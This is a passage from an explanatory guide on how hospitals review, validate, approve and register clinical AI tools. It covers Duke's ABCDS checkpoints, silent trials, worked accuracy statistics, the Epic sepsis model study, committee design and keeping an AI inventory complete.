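When a proposal reaches the front of the queue, reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough to let staff use the tool on patients. They rarely have all the evidence at once. A model that did well on past records may do worse on live data, and one that predicts well on live data may still not change what anyone does. Duke Health therefore requires a recorded review at each of several checkpoints before a tool can proceed.

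### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme grew out of a surge in predictive algorithms in 2017 and 2018, Smith (2025) reports in *Duke Health’s AI Prescription*. Michael Pencina, then Duke Health's chief data scientist, described the situation as "relative chaos". A new committee based its approach on the principles the FDA uses to evaluate medical devices, and staff later adapted it for generative AI.

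*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that Duke's ABCDS Oversight programme was managing 52 models, added since January 2021. This count predates ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to today's number. In July 2026 Duke Health still described ABCDS Oversight as its framework for assessing, deploying and monitoring algorithms used in care.

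Duke Health divides a tool's life into four stages: design, selection or development; testing; demonstration; and deployment. A product that Duke buys starts with selection. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes the early stages for a predictive model, in which evaluators measure its clinical performance on past records and then run it on current patients in a silent evaluation.

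Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) shows what reviewers ask for before a tool goes into real use, and its *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) shows what they ask for when they later review how the tool is doing. Both forms are drafts from May 2024 for the programme's fast track, so the current versions may differ.

| Subject | Evidence before real use | Evidence for sustained use |
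|---|---|---|
| Overall case | Summary of conclusions; benefits weighed against harm from false alarms, missed cases or invented output | The same |
| Clinical value and safety | Results on prospective data; a check on a small, representative group of patients; updated risk analysis; data quality | A check on a small, representative group; latest findings on performance, clinical impact and adoption |
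| Monitoring | Chosen measures, how often to check them, and criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool | Updated plan, if needed |
| Users | Training materials, screenshots and a fact sheet | No separate item |
| Record | Updated registration; changes that could affect the tool's regulatory status | Updated registration; any such changes |

Duke's fast track requires more than Mayo Clinic's half-hour review, which mostly determines whether a tool is a medical device. Duke's reviewers accept brief summaries but still want results from Duke's own patients. They may also require a research protocol with ethics board approval before anyone uses the tool in patient care.

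The fast track covers FDA-cleared products too. For these, Duke's reviewers ask for results from a test environment, calibration data and details of how staff have configured the software. UW Health's committee doesn't necessarily review such products. Duke's rule seems safer, because FDA clearance rarely comes with data on patient outcomes. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (2026) advises hospitals to ask what prospective evidence exists, whether it comes from patients and workflows like their own, and which endpoint the study measured.

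Setting the criteria for withdrawal before the tool goes live is probably the most useful item on the readiness form. Once clinicians depend on a tool, its sponsor can argue that a disappointing result is good enough. Teams must also choose fairness measures before launch, but the later monitoring report covers performance, clinical impact and adoption, and mentions fairness only in the general summary. A centre that copies the monitoring report should add a line for results by patient group.

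The forms are based on an implementation guide in which Duke staff turned five principles into evaluation criteria. A tool should be safe and clinically valuable, treat groups of patients fairly, be practical enough for staff to adopt, be open to scrutiny and have someone accountable for it, and comply with regulations. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*, their paper on the guide, illustrates it with four technologies that Duke reviewed. The staff conclude that the guide can lead to safer and fairer algorithms. The four examples make this plausible, but they come from the people who run the process and don't show how the tools would have performed without the guide.

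Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the programme at Duke University, says in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that her team does not go ahead with a tool if the answers to its questions are unclear, or if the tool creates more risk than benefit.

### Local validation on past records

In local validation, a hospital tests a tool on its own patients and data before relying on it. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, another chapter of Davis's guide for academic medical centres, stresses that a vendor's data cannot replace the hospital's own, even if some of the vendor's data comes from similar institutions.

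For a predictive model, evaluators can work through these steps:

1. Define the outcome, the patients to include and the moment at which the model makes its prediction.
2. Collect past records and remove anything that staff entered after that moment.
3. Run the model at the threshold the hospital plans to use.
4. Compare the predictions with what happened, overall and for each group of patients.

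The second step is easy to get wrong. If the records include antibiotic orders, a sepsis model can look accurate merely by relying on those orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Such a model would help few of the many patients it classifies correctly.

The last step depends on knowing what really happened, which the records don't always show. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 89 professionals between April 2022 and January 2023, 70 of them from partner organisations in a US network that included six large academic health systems. Some interviewees warned that the outcome labels in past data can be inaccurate, so testing against those labels may not be enough. A hospital can have clinicians read a sample of charts to find out how often the labels are wrong.

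### Silent trials on live data

The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data while staff work as usual and never see its output. Evaluators can then find problems that do not appear in past records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model three hours late or a field that nurses no longer fill in.

*DEPLOYR*, a 2023 paper from Stanford, describes software that lets a hospital run researchers' models inside its electronic health record. The team used it to run 12 models silently, each predicting a laboratory result when a clinician clicked a button in the record. The models performed differently on live data than the team had estimated from past records, and detecting such differences is the main reason to run a silent trial.

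At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, the committee decides whether a newly requested model should run in the background first. After six months, it decides whether the model is fit for clinical use, according to the *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*. The committee can also have several similar models run at once to compare them, which saves work because the hospital has to check each patient's outcome only once.

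Nurses don't see the output of a silent trial, so it can't show whether they would trust an alert, ignore it or act on it too readily. A hospital needs a small pilot to learn that. Kim and colleagues' interviewees recommended introducing tools gradually to limit the harm from unforeseen problems.

Reviewers should also decide before the trial what the evaluators will do if the tool's hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. Acting on the output would distort the results, but ignoring a warning becomes hard to defend once the tool has proved reliable. One option is to check the results on set dates and end the trial early if they are clearly good.

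### What the accuracy figures mean on the ward

Vendors often describe an alert by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who trigger it, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition who do not. A committee cannot work out from these figures alone how many alerts will be right. Suppose an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it for 10,000 admissions a year.

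| | 5% of patients have the condition | 2% of patients have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 160 |
| Missed patients | 100 | 40 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 30% | About 14% |

The alert would need a specificity of about 96% to get back to 30% in the second hospital. Staff can usually raise specificity by setting a higher threshold, but the alert would then catch fewer of the 200 patients.

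An alert that is right only 14% of the time may still be worth having. The second hospital would get 1,140 alerts a year, or about three a day. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each one, the checks would take 95 hours a year and identify 160 patients, or roughly 36 minutes per patient identified. That is worthwhile if the condition is deadly and nobody would otherwise have noticed it, but much less so if doctors had already spotted most of the 160 or if every alert leads to a scan. Before deciding whether an alert's accuracy is acceptable, reviewers should ask what staff will do in response to it.

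### Why small groups leave reviewers unsure

Committees also want to know whether a tool works equally well for different groups of patients. Suppose 800 of the first hospital's 10,000 admissions are patients who speak little English, and 5% of them, or 40, have the condition. If the alert detects 32 of those 40 cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, the same as for everyone else.

The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of cases. For a sensitivity of 80% in 40 cases, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 0.12, so the true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If the alert had caught only 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%, the range would have been about 56% to 84%. That range still includes 80%, so the committee could not tell whether the alert was seriously less sensitive in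 this group or had missed more cases by chance.

The 800 admissions don't narrow the margin of error much, because only patients who have the condition count towards sensitivity. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to 5 percentage points takes about 246 cases, six times the current number. Collecting them at this hospital would take about six years. A six-month silent trial covering all patients would give 250 cases if prevalence were 5%, enough for an overall margin of 5 points. At 2% prevalence, it would give 100 cases and a margin of 8 points.

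A committee in this position can pool results with other hospitals that use the same tool, or approve the tool and set a date for re-examining the group. It shouldn't record "no difference found" as evidence that the tool is fair. Some of Kim and colleagues' interviewees proposed adjusting a model's thresholds where its performance differs between groups. This can help when the difference is real, but with 40 cases a hospital could easily be adjusting for a chance difference.

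### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

The best-known local test of a vendor's model took place at Michigan Medicine. Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model, which was built into its health record, but there was little independent evidence of its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They did in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

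The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model in its own documents, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63.

At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so about 12% of the flags were right. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%. On the same patients, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have been right about 36% of the time, so the rarity of sepsis doesn't explain the poor result.

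The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. An alert was most likely to change care for these patients.

The Michigan study covers one health system, and a different definition of sepsis would have changed the numbers. It still influenced how hospitals thought about vendors' models. *Duke works to create AI algorithmic oversight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited the study's finding when describing the concerns around Duke's new committee.

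The results apply to an old version of the model. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling it. The company changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' records before using it. A committee considering the current version needs results for that version, and the 2021 figures alone are not a reason to reject it. Training the model locally should help with differences between hospitals, but it also leaves each hospital with a model that nobody else has tested, which makes the hospital's own validation even more necessary.

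### Reviewing text that has no single right answer

Reviewers can count how often a sepsis alert is right, but not how often an AI-drafted reply to a patient is right, because two good doctors would write different replies and both might be fine. Reviewers first have to decide what makes a reply good or dangerous, then score each quality separately.

Duke researchers have published a framework called SCRIBE for evaluating AI scribes, and used a related one to evaluate the Epic tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. According to Duke Health, they compared clinicians' feedback with automated measures of qualities such as clarity, completeness and safety. The drafts did well on tone and readability but less well on completeness. Axios' *Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting* (2025) reported that providers sometimes had to edit drafts significantly because critical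 information was missing.

This pattern is a problem for a committee that relies on a pilot group's impressions. A busy doctor can see at a glance that a draft is polite and well written, but has to remember the patient's question and history to notice what is missing. An average score across all qualities could also hide omissions, because a high score for tone could offset a missing warning, so each quality that affects safety needs its own pass mark.

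In simulated visits, actors follow a script with, say, 20 facts that belong in the note. This gives evaluators something closer to a right answer, so they can count how many facts the scribe leaves out and how many it invents. For real visits, two clinicians can score the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the scoring guide needs work before anyone uses it to judge the software. It also helps to mix in notes that doctors wrote unaided, without telling the scorers which ones they are, because doctors' notes contain errors too.

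Automated scoring, such as UW Health's use of a second AI system to check chart summaries, lets a hospital examine far more text. The hospital should first check the automated scores against clinicians' scores, paying most attention to serious errors. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a scoring program that never reports any will still match the clinicians' findings 98% of the time.

Sample size also matters. If reviewers read 100 notes and find no dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, so a hospital that produces 500 notes a day might be filing 15 dangerous ones daily. Reading 1,000 notes without finding an error lowers the upper limit to about 0.3%, or one or two dangerous notes a day. Few committees can read that many notes before approval, so it makes sense to approve a scribe for one or two clinics first and extend its use as the sample grows.

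### When the vendor withholds information

Reviewers who ask a vendor how it built and tested a product may get very little information. Kim and colleagues' interviewees reported that vendors often didn't have the necessary material or weren't willing to share it. A vendor that considers its results by patient group confidential may share them under a non-disclosure agreement. If it never measured performance by patient group, an agreement won't help, but the hospital has learned something about how carefully the vendor works.

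The best time to ask a vendor for information is before the hospital commits to a purchase. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* recommends requiring a model card at intake, because this exposes many gaps while the hospital can still decline. Legal disclosure rules help only with the vendors and tools they cover.

A hospital can also test a product without knowing how it works. Wong and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis model using its scores and the patients' outcomes, without needing Epic's code. A silent trial doesn't need the code either, so a vendor's secrecy about its methods is not a reason to skip one. But such a test covers only the patients and the product version included in it. Reviewers still won't know which inputs the model depends on, so they can't predict what will happen when the laboratory changes its equipment or the vendor releases an update.

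*Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* argues that health record vendors can't simply assure hospitals and patients that their opaque internal procedures are robust. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says the institution is responsible for local approval, whatever documents the vendor supplies, and recommends that the institution keep an independent record of which version of a tool it is using.

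If the missing information matters, the committee can approve a narrower use, such as adults only, or make approval depend on a local test. If the vendor won't allow a test either, the committee should refuse a high-risk tool. A single hospital has little bargaining power over its record vendor, but it can usually leave an optional feature switched off.

Some hospitals build their own tools, and Kim and colleagues' interviewees saw full knowledge of how a model was made as the main benefit. They did not find buying reliably cheaper, because adapting a bought model to local conditions also cost money. They also described many cases in which software with simple decision rules would have done the job with fewer resources and more transparency. A committee should ask about that option before a team starts building.

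### Advice or veto

Hospitals differ in who makes the final decision. Parker and colleagues found that some left it to the person who controls the tool's budget, with the review as guidance. At others, the review team or a larger governance group decided, or executives decided on the reviewers' recommendation. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only raise concerns and suggest ways to reduce the risks.

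Leaving the decision to the budget holder is quick, and it puts responsibility on someone who will live with the result. However, that person often requested the tool and already expects it to help the department. This hardly matters for low-risk tools. For high-risk ones, a committee veto on safety grounds seems better, with a right of appeal to executives who must give their reasons in writing. An advisory committee can work nearly as well if executives take its advice seriously, but a new requester can't know whether they will.

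Michigan Medicine's committee falls somewhere in between. Sponsors should get its endorsement before they seek IT resources or put a tool into clinical or operational use, and the IT department seeks its guidance before committing staff. The committee's refusal is therefore close to a veto for any tool that needs IT work, but has less force for other tools. A separate committee decides on extra funding.

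An endorsement there requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine voting departments represented. Unanimity lets a lone nurse or ethicist block a tool that everyone else supports. It also makes the result depend on attendance. Suppose each department has one voter, and each voter independently has a 95% chance of supporting a good tool. The tool has a 63% chance of passing with all nine present, compared with 74% if only six attend. Those six departments may also not include nursing or ethics. A committee could prevent this by requiring certain members to attend when a proposal falls in their field.

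Michigan's committee can either endorse a proposal or defer it. After a deferral, the sponsor may spend months trying to revive a hopeless idea, even though deferral sounds kinder than refusal. When a committee defers a tool, it should state what evidence would change the decision and when it will review the tool again.

Approvals also need to be detailed. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that an oversight body approve a tool's intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses, required data, clinical owner, monitoring measures and update procedure. If a committee approves only "the sepsis tool", it will later have trouble telling whether a clinic is using the tool in ways the committee did not allow.

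Committees refuse too few proposals if they find it embarrassing to abandon work. Kim and colleagues' interviewees thought an organisation should be willing to abandon a tool at any point. They reported that organisations often abandoned tools that had lost their value, cost too much, failed in a pilot or wouldn't work with existing systems. Many found these decisions hard because they had no standard way of making them. Mount Sinai's board votes again after the trial, which at least gives it a set time to consider stopping.

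### One committee or several

A health system with a dozen hospitals can review tools centrally or let each hospital review its own. Parker and colleagues found that smaller systems, and those with less AI expertise, generally preferred central review, while very large systems varied in their approach. In some, a central team made detailed recommendations and local leaders decided. Others handled legal and privacy questions centrally but let each site assess performance and clinical fit. Still others reviewed system-wide software centrally and departmental tools locally.

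The best option is to divide the work by question, settling some questions centrally and others at each site. A contract has the same terms at every site, so one lawyer can read it once. The alert in the worked example, however, would be right twice as often in one hospital as in the other, and only a test at each site would reveal that. A small site may have no statistician, but a central team can run the analysis on that site's data and leave the decision about workflow to the site's nurses and doctors.

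Local committees may also repeat each other's work or reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Many of the larger systems told Parker and colleagues that they were trying to keep their locations in contact to avoid repetition. Sharing refusals would be especially useful because a vendor turned down by one hospital can easily approach another.

Parker and colleagues concluded that governance structures can vary widely and still be effective. Their evidence is a good guide to the options, but it comes from discussions with health systems that had already set up such structures. They did not compare patient outcomes or error rates between them, so the evidence does not show whether a central committee catches more bad tools than a local one.

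### Who reviews the tools

Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists two co-chairs, one from the medical school and one from the health system, and the leaders of subcommittees on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. They include a university lawyer, the executive director of the ethics board, a biostatistician and several physicians. Two members have nursing backgrounds, and another is the medical school's associate dean for innovation and partnership. The membership has since changed, and Pencina, a former co-chair, now works for UnitedHealth Group, an insurance and health care company.

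The subcommittees let people with the right training examine the details, so the main committee doesn't have to check both calibration curves and contract clauses itself. Hospitals with too few experts for this can train the staff they have. Some health systems in Parker and colleagues' study taught their existing software reviewers what to ask about AI.

A committee needs clinical staff more than any other members. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that algorithms were typically evaluated by business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care. The interviews have a similar imbalance, since 12 of the 70 people from partner organisations had primarily clinical roles and 34 had technical ones. Duke Health has publicised a paper by its staff on the lack of explicit nursing representation in a national code of conduct for health AI. Nurses answer many of the alerts that committees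 approve, so they are likely to know whether a check that is supposed to take five minutes takes longer.

### Conflicts of interest

At an academic centre, the people best able to judge a model often build models themselves. For example, a co-chair of Duke's evaluation subcommittee is a surgeon who develops prediction models. That experience is valuable for reviewing other people's models, but reviewers would have reason to step aside when the model is their own.

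Joyce and colleagues recommend separating the people who deploy a tool from those who oversee it. The deployment team should include someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology, even when the tool comes from a vendor. This team documents the known risks, judges how severe and how likely they are, and submits the tool for review. A governance team oversees the deployment and, if possible, should share no members with the deployment team.

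A small hospital with two data scientists may not be able to keep a tool's developer out of the review. In that case, the developer can present the work and answer questions, but should leave before the others discuss the decision and vote. For a high-risk tool, the hospital could ask a data scientist from another centre to check the analysis.

Kim and colleagues heard that a clinical leader with a prior connection to a vendor could start a purchase without a thorough central evaluation. Some organisations had set up enterprise-wide committees to prevent such hasty purchases. A committee can do this only if it knows about the connection, so sponsors should disclose consulting fees, shares and research funding on the proposal form.

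A hospital may have a financial stake in a tool it reviews. Duke's reviewers ask for any finalised plans or agreements for commercial use of algorithms developed at Duke. This practice is worth copying, because a committee ought to know when its employer hopes to sell the tool under review. Duke has also worked with the company Avanade to develop governance software that runs on Microsoft's cloud. There is no sign that this has affected a decision, but committee members who worked on the software should disclose that work when a related product comes up for review.

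### How patients take part

Patients seldom take part in these decisions, even though the decisions affect them. The health systems in Parker and colleagues' study wanted to include patients but reported legal and practical obstacles to showing outsiders the full review. They also found it hard to recruit patients with relevant knowledge or to train others well enough. Some consulted an existing patient committee when a tool seemed to call for it, while others brought in ethics professionals who knew about patients' opinions.

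Michigan Medicine gives ethics a vote but lists its Office of Patient Experience as a non-voting consulting guest that attends as needed. Duke's published committee list includes no patient representative. Kim and colleagues found that involving people from underserved communities from the start was more an aspiration than a common practice among their interviewees.

An ethicist can report patients' survey answers but can't say what it is like to get a frightening call because of a false alarm. Lack of technical training is also a weaker objection to including patients in the review than it looks, because nobody needs to understand calibration to have a view on whether an AI system should answer a cancer patient's phone call, whether patients should be able to refuse a scribe, or how many needless follow-up tests are acceptable for each illness found early.

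A hospital can avoid much of the legal difficulty by having patients read a plain summary that leaves out the vendor's confidential terms, much as Stanford's patient panel reads a draft report. Two or three patients could comment on every high-risk proposal before the committee votes, and the committee could write back to say what it did with their comments.

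## Building a registry and keeping it complete

Once a committee has approved a tool, the hospital needs a lasting record of what the committee approved. A registry, which many sources call an inventory, is the central record of the AI tools that staff have proposed, are using or have retired. In a small hospital it can be a spreadsheet.

With a registry, a hospital knows which AI tools it is running and whom to call when one goes wrong. Staff can also search it for affected tools when, for example, a vendor recalls a version, the laboratory system goes down, or a state passes a law on chatbots that talk to patients. Without a registry, someone has to email every department and rely on all of them to reply.

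US federal agencies, which publish inventories of their AI, faced such a change in 2026. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had ordered them to drop their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software. The inventories mentioned Anthropic's Claude model 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), so the agencies could start with those entries. But a search for "Claude" would miss any product that runs on the model and is listed only under another company's name. A hospital should therefore record the seller and, if it can find out, the underlying model.

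### The California letters

On 31 August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the chief executives of 30 hospitals. The letters opened an inquiry into whether commercial health care algorithms discriminate by race or ethnicity. According to the California Hospital Association, Bonta asked for a list of all the purchased or commercially available decision-making tools that each hospital used in four areas:

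- clinical decisions, such as risk prediction, diagnosis and triage
- managing the health and care of groups of patients
- operations, such as scheduling operating rooms
- payment, including billing, coding and prior authorisation

Hospitals also had to explain what each tool was for, how it informed decisions, and which policies and training applied. They had to name whoever was responsible for evaluating the tools and making sure they did not disadvantage patients by race or another protected characteristic. Replies were due by 15 October (Mintz, *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, 2022), so hospitals had about six weeks.

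That is not long for a hospital that has to ask each department what it uses. UW Health's committee leaves out purely financial models, so it couldn't have answered the payment question from its own records. But a list made only to answer the letter would omit tools built in-house, and an academic centre may have many of those.

The letters strengthened the case for a central inventory, but many health systems were already thinking about how to govern AI, according to Parker and colleagues. It is hard to establish how many hospitals built an inventory as a result. Bonta offered the recipients confidentiality and his office would not name them, according to KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California’s AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms*.

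A background paper from the California Assembly says that many hospitals in the inquiry reported relying on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and having little insight into how vendors modelled their data. So a hospital could list every tool, name a person responsible for each, and still know nothing about bias beyond the vendor's claims. A registry entry should therefore show who tested the tool and on whose patients.

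### What each entry contains

According to Joyce and colleagues, many health systems already keep inventories that list what each tool is for, who made it, which version is running and what data it uses. The inventories also record whether the hospital has approved the tool, who is responsible for it, its known risks and how staff monitor it. The table gives a fuller set of fields, with an invented record for a sepsis alarm.

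| Field | Why it is there | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Stays the same if the name changes | AI-087, ward sepsis alarm |
| Purpose | Shows which use the committee approved | Prompts a nurse to assess a patient for sepsis; not approved for starting treatment without a doctor's order |
| Users | Shows whom to train and whom to warn | Nurses and doctors on eight wards |
| Patients covered | Keeps the tool to patients like those in the tests | Inpatients aged 18 or over, except maternity patients |
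| Vendor and version | Helps staff act on a recall or update | Health record vendor; version 3.1, live since 2 March 2026 |
| Inputs | Helps staff act on an outage or a change in data | Age, vital signs, white cell count, lactate |
| Risk tier | Sets the evidence and reviews the tool needs | Tier 3, because a missed case can be fatal |
| Approvals | Shows who agreed to what, and on what evidence | Silent trial approved 9 June 2025; use approved 17 February 2026 after six months of local results |
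| Owner | Gives one person who answers for the tool | M. Okafor, sepsis nurse lead (technical contact: J. Lind, IT) |
| Monitoring plan | Fixes what staff measure and when they step in | Monthly share of alarms that are right and of cases missed; pause if under 10% of alarms are right for two months |
| Fallback | Lets care continue if the tool is off | Nurses use the screening checklist every four hours |
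| Next review date | Makes someone look at the tool again | 17 February 2027 |
| Status | Shows whether the tool affects patients now | In use |

Staff need the inputs field when the laboratory replaces its lactate test. A search for "lactate" would bring up this alarm and any other tool that depends on the result, so their owners could check them before the switch.

Blank fields are ambiguous. An empty "known risks" field might mean that reviewers found none, that they never looked, or that someone forgot to fill it in. A hospital can avoid this by making staff choose between "none found", "not yet assessed" and "not applicable". Fixed choices also make the status, tier and vendor fields searchable, but the purpose field needs a sentence or two of prose.

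People may leave a tool out of the registry if the form is long, so the registry should copy whatever it can from the intake form and the committee's decision. For a low-tier tool, the purpose, vendor, owner, status and review date may be enough. Vendors' model cards can fill some of the technical fields, although HHS has proposed to stop requiring them for certified health software. California's attorney general opposed that proposal (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, 2026).

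### Models, products and uses

A hospital also has to decide what counts as one entry. Suppose a language model runs inside two products, a scribe and a chart summariser, and staff use the summariser both for shift handovers and for letters to insurers. The registry could count this as one model, two products or three uses. Listing models makes it easy to see what an update will affect, while a list of products matches the contracts and a list of uses matches what the committee approved.

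A list of products can leave out how clinics use them. The California Assembly's paper describes how the University of California, San Francisco, found bias in an algorithm that predicted missed appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics double-booked patients from poor and marginalised groups more often than others. A registry entry that said only "appointment prediction, in use" would not show whether a clinic was double-booking these patients or sending them reminders.

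The best structure for a registry seems to be one entry for each use of a tool, linked to separate records for the product and the model. When the vendor replaces the model, staff update one record and can see every use the change affects. The drawback is that the list is longer and staff have more owners to chase.

This arrangement does not work for a general chatbot, which staff may use in thousands of ways. Joyce and colleagues propose that the team deploying such a tool define its range of uses and assess its safety across that range. The hospital can then register the range as one entry and require a new entry for any use outside it.

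A registry can miss a use of AI even when the vendor is listed, as happened at HHS. Alongside its AI inventory, HHS keeps a list of common commercial AI applications, which includes xAI software for drafting documents and managing social media posts. But FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found no entry for a government nutrition website that sends the public to xAI's chatbot, Grok, with their health questions.

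### Pending, refused and retired tools

Listing pending proposals helps staff spot duplicates, and recording the reasons for a refusal saves the next reviewer from starting again. Some hospitals may still prefer to list only the tools in use, since a shorter list is easier to keep accurate. A record of refusals also gives the hospital a better chance of noticing when a department uses a refused tool anyway, although hospital lawyers may worry that the record would look bad if a patient then came to harm.

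The price of keeping everything is that the total means very little. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, listed 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory. C4ISRNET's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) described all of them as operating. MeriTalk gives the breakdown:

| Status in VA's 2025 inventory | Uses |
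|---|---|
| Deployed | 138 |
| Pilot | 21 |
| Pre-deployment | 136 |
| Retired | 72 |

According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), the VA's inventory grew from 227 to 367 entries in a year, or by 62%, while the number in active use rose from 130 to 138, or by 6%. Only 38% of the entries in the latest inventory were deployed. Hospital executives who get only the total could easily conclude that AI use had jumped.

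VA's "retired" status also covers both AI uses whose development stopped and those that staff had relied on. One retired entry was MARS, a tool for sorting IT incident tickets by whether they might affect patient safety. The 2024 inventory listed it only as "initiated", so it may never have gone into use. Someone investigating a past injury needs to know whether a retired tool was ever used, since one that never went live can't have caused the injury.

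A hospital could use eight statuses: proposed, silent trial, pilot, in use, paused, retired, abandoned before use, and refused. Each change of status needs a date. Entries for retired tools should stay in the registry for at least as long as the hospital keeps the charts of the patients those tools affected.

### Versions and owners that change

When a tool changes version, staff should add a dated line to the registry and keep the old one. Suppose a patient is harmed in May, the vendor updates the tool in June, and the hospital investigates in August. If the registry shows only the current version, the investigators may test the wrong software and find nothing wrong.

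An update that changes a model's inputs should reopen the approvals field in the registry, while a corrected spelling mistake on the screen needs only a date. VA has used a model called REACH VET since 2017 to identify the veterans in the top 0.1% for suicide risk. Nextgov/FCW reports that version 2.0, released in 2025, added risk factors such as military sexual trauma. The name and purpose stayed the same, but new inputs can change which patients a model identifies, so the evidence for the old version may no longer apply.

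A vendor might replace a model on its own servers without changing the product's version number, even if its contract requires it to report changes. The registry can then record only when the hospital learned of the change.

Owners also change jobs, and hospitals have to track this themselves because vendors won't notify them. If 15% of owners switch jobs in a year, a hospital with 120 tools and a different owner for each would lose 18 owners. Joyce and colleagues say that hospitals should reassign accountability when people move. The simplest way is probably to add a question about tool ownership to the form that managers complete when someone leaves. At Duke Health, each tool has both a clinical owner and a model owner, so it still has one owner if the other leaves. The two owners need to know which of them makes the final decision.

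Even with these prompts, entries become outdated. The AI team can ask every owner to confirm their record twice a year, and call those who don't reply. At 20 minutes per check, 120 tools would take 80 hours a year. This is little time compared with a full review, but it has to be part of someone's job.

### Who may see the registry

Hospitals often give clinicians, safety teams and operational leaders different levels of access, according to Joyce and colleagues. A nurse needs to know a tool's purpose, limits, status and owner, but not its contract price. A description of the tool's security weaknesses could help an attacker.

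There is a good case for letting all staff search the registry. They will notice when a tool used on their own ward is missing, whereas an AI team with sole access has to find every mistake itself. Staff can also find an approved tool before they look for an unapproved one.

Joyce and colleagues also suggest that hospitals share selected entries through platforms that let each hospital control which data go to which organisation. The hospitals would have to agree on what the fields mean, because one could list a tool as a "pilot" when another would list it as "in use".

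### Checking the registry against other records

Staff can test whether the registry is complete by comparing it with lists that other offices keep for their own reasons.

| Record | What to compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Vendors and products on contracts, invoices and purchase cards | Free tools, in-house models, features added to existing products |
| Health record configuration | Models and AI functions switched on, and the departments that see them | Tools that run outside the health record |
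| Network logs | AI services that hospital computers contact | Personal phones on mobile data, AI that runs inside approved software |

The health record is a good place to begin. The California Assembly's paper cites 2023 survey data in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals used models from their health record's developer. If an analyst can export the list of active models, they may be able to check a large part of the registry in an afternoon.

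Matching the lists takes judgement because purchasing may know a tool by its seller, IT by the name of a server and the ward by a nickname. The identifier makes matching easier if staff add it to the contract and the IT record when they register the tool.

The hospital should check the registry against the health record, and the health record against the registry. A tool that is in the health record but not in the registry needs an owner and a review. A tool that is listed as "in use" but that nobody can find may have been off for a year, and the hospital may still be paying for it.

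Outside auditors can find gaps that an organisation has missed. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the US tax agency's inventory omitted some of the agency's uses of AI. A hospital's internal audit department could run a similar check, preferably using someone who had no part in building the registry.

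### Estimating how many tools are missing

These comparisons reveal missing tools one at a time. A hospital can also estimate how many it has yet to find, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

In a hospital, the registry is the first catch and an independent search is the second. Suppose the registry has 120 tools in use. Auditors who have not seen it search the hospital and find 60 tools, of which 45 are registered. The registry therefore covers 45/60, or 75%, of what they found. If it covers the same share of all the hospital's tools, then:

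total = 120 × 60 / 45 = 160

About 40 tools would be unregistered. The auditors have found 15 of them, so about 25 would be on neither list.

The result is rough because the search found only 60 tools. The margin of error on 75% is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/60), or about 11 percentage points. Coverage could plausibly be from 64% to 86%, or between 140 and 187 tools. That is precise enough to show that the registry has a serious gap, but a rise from 75% to 80% the next year could easily be chance.

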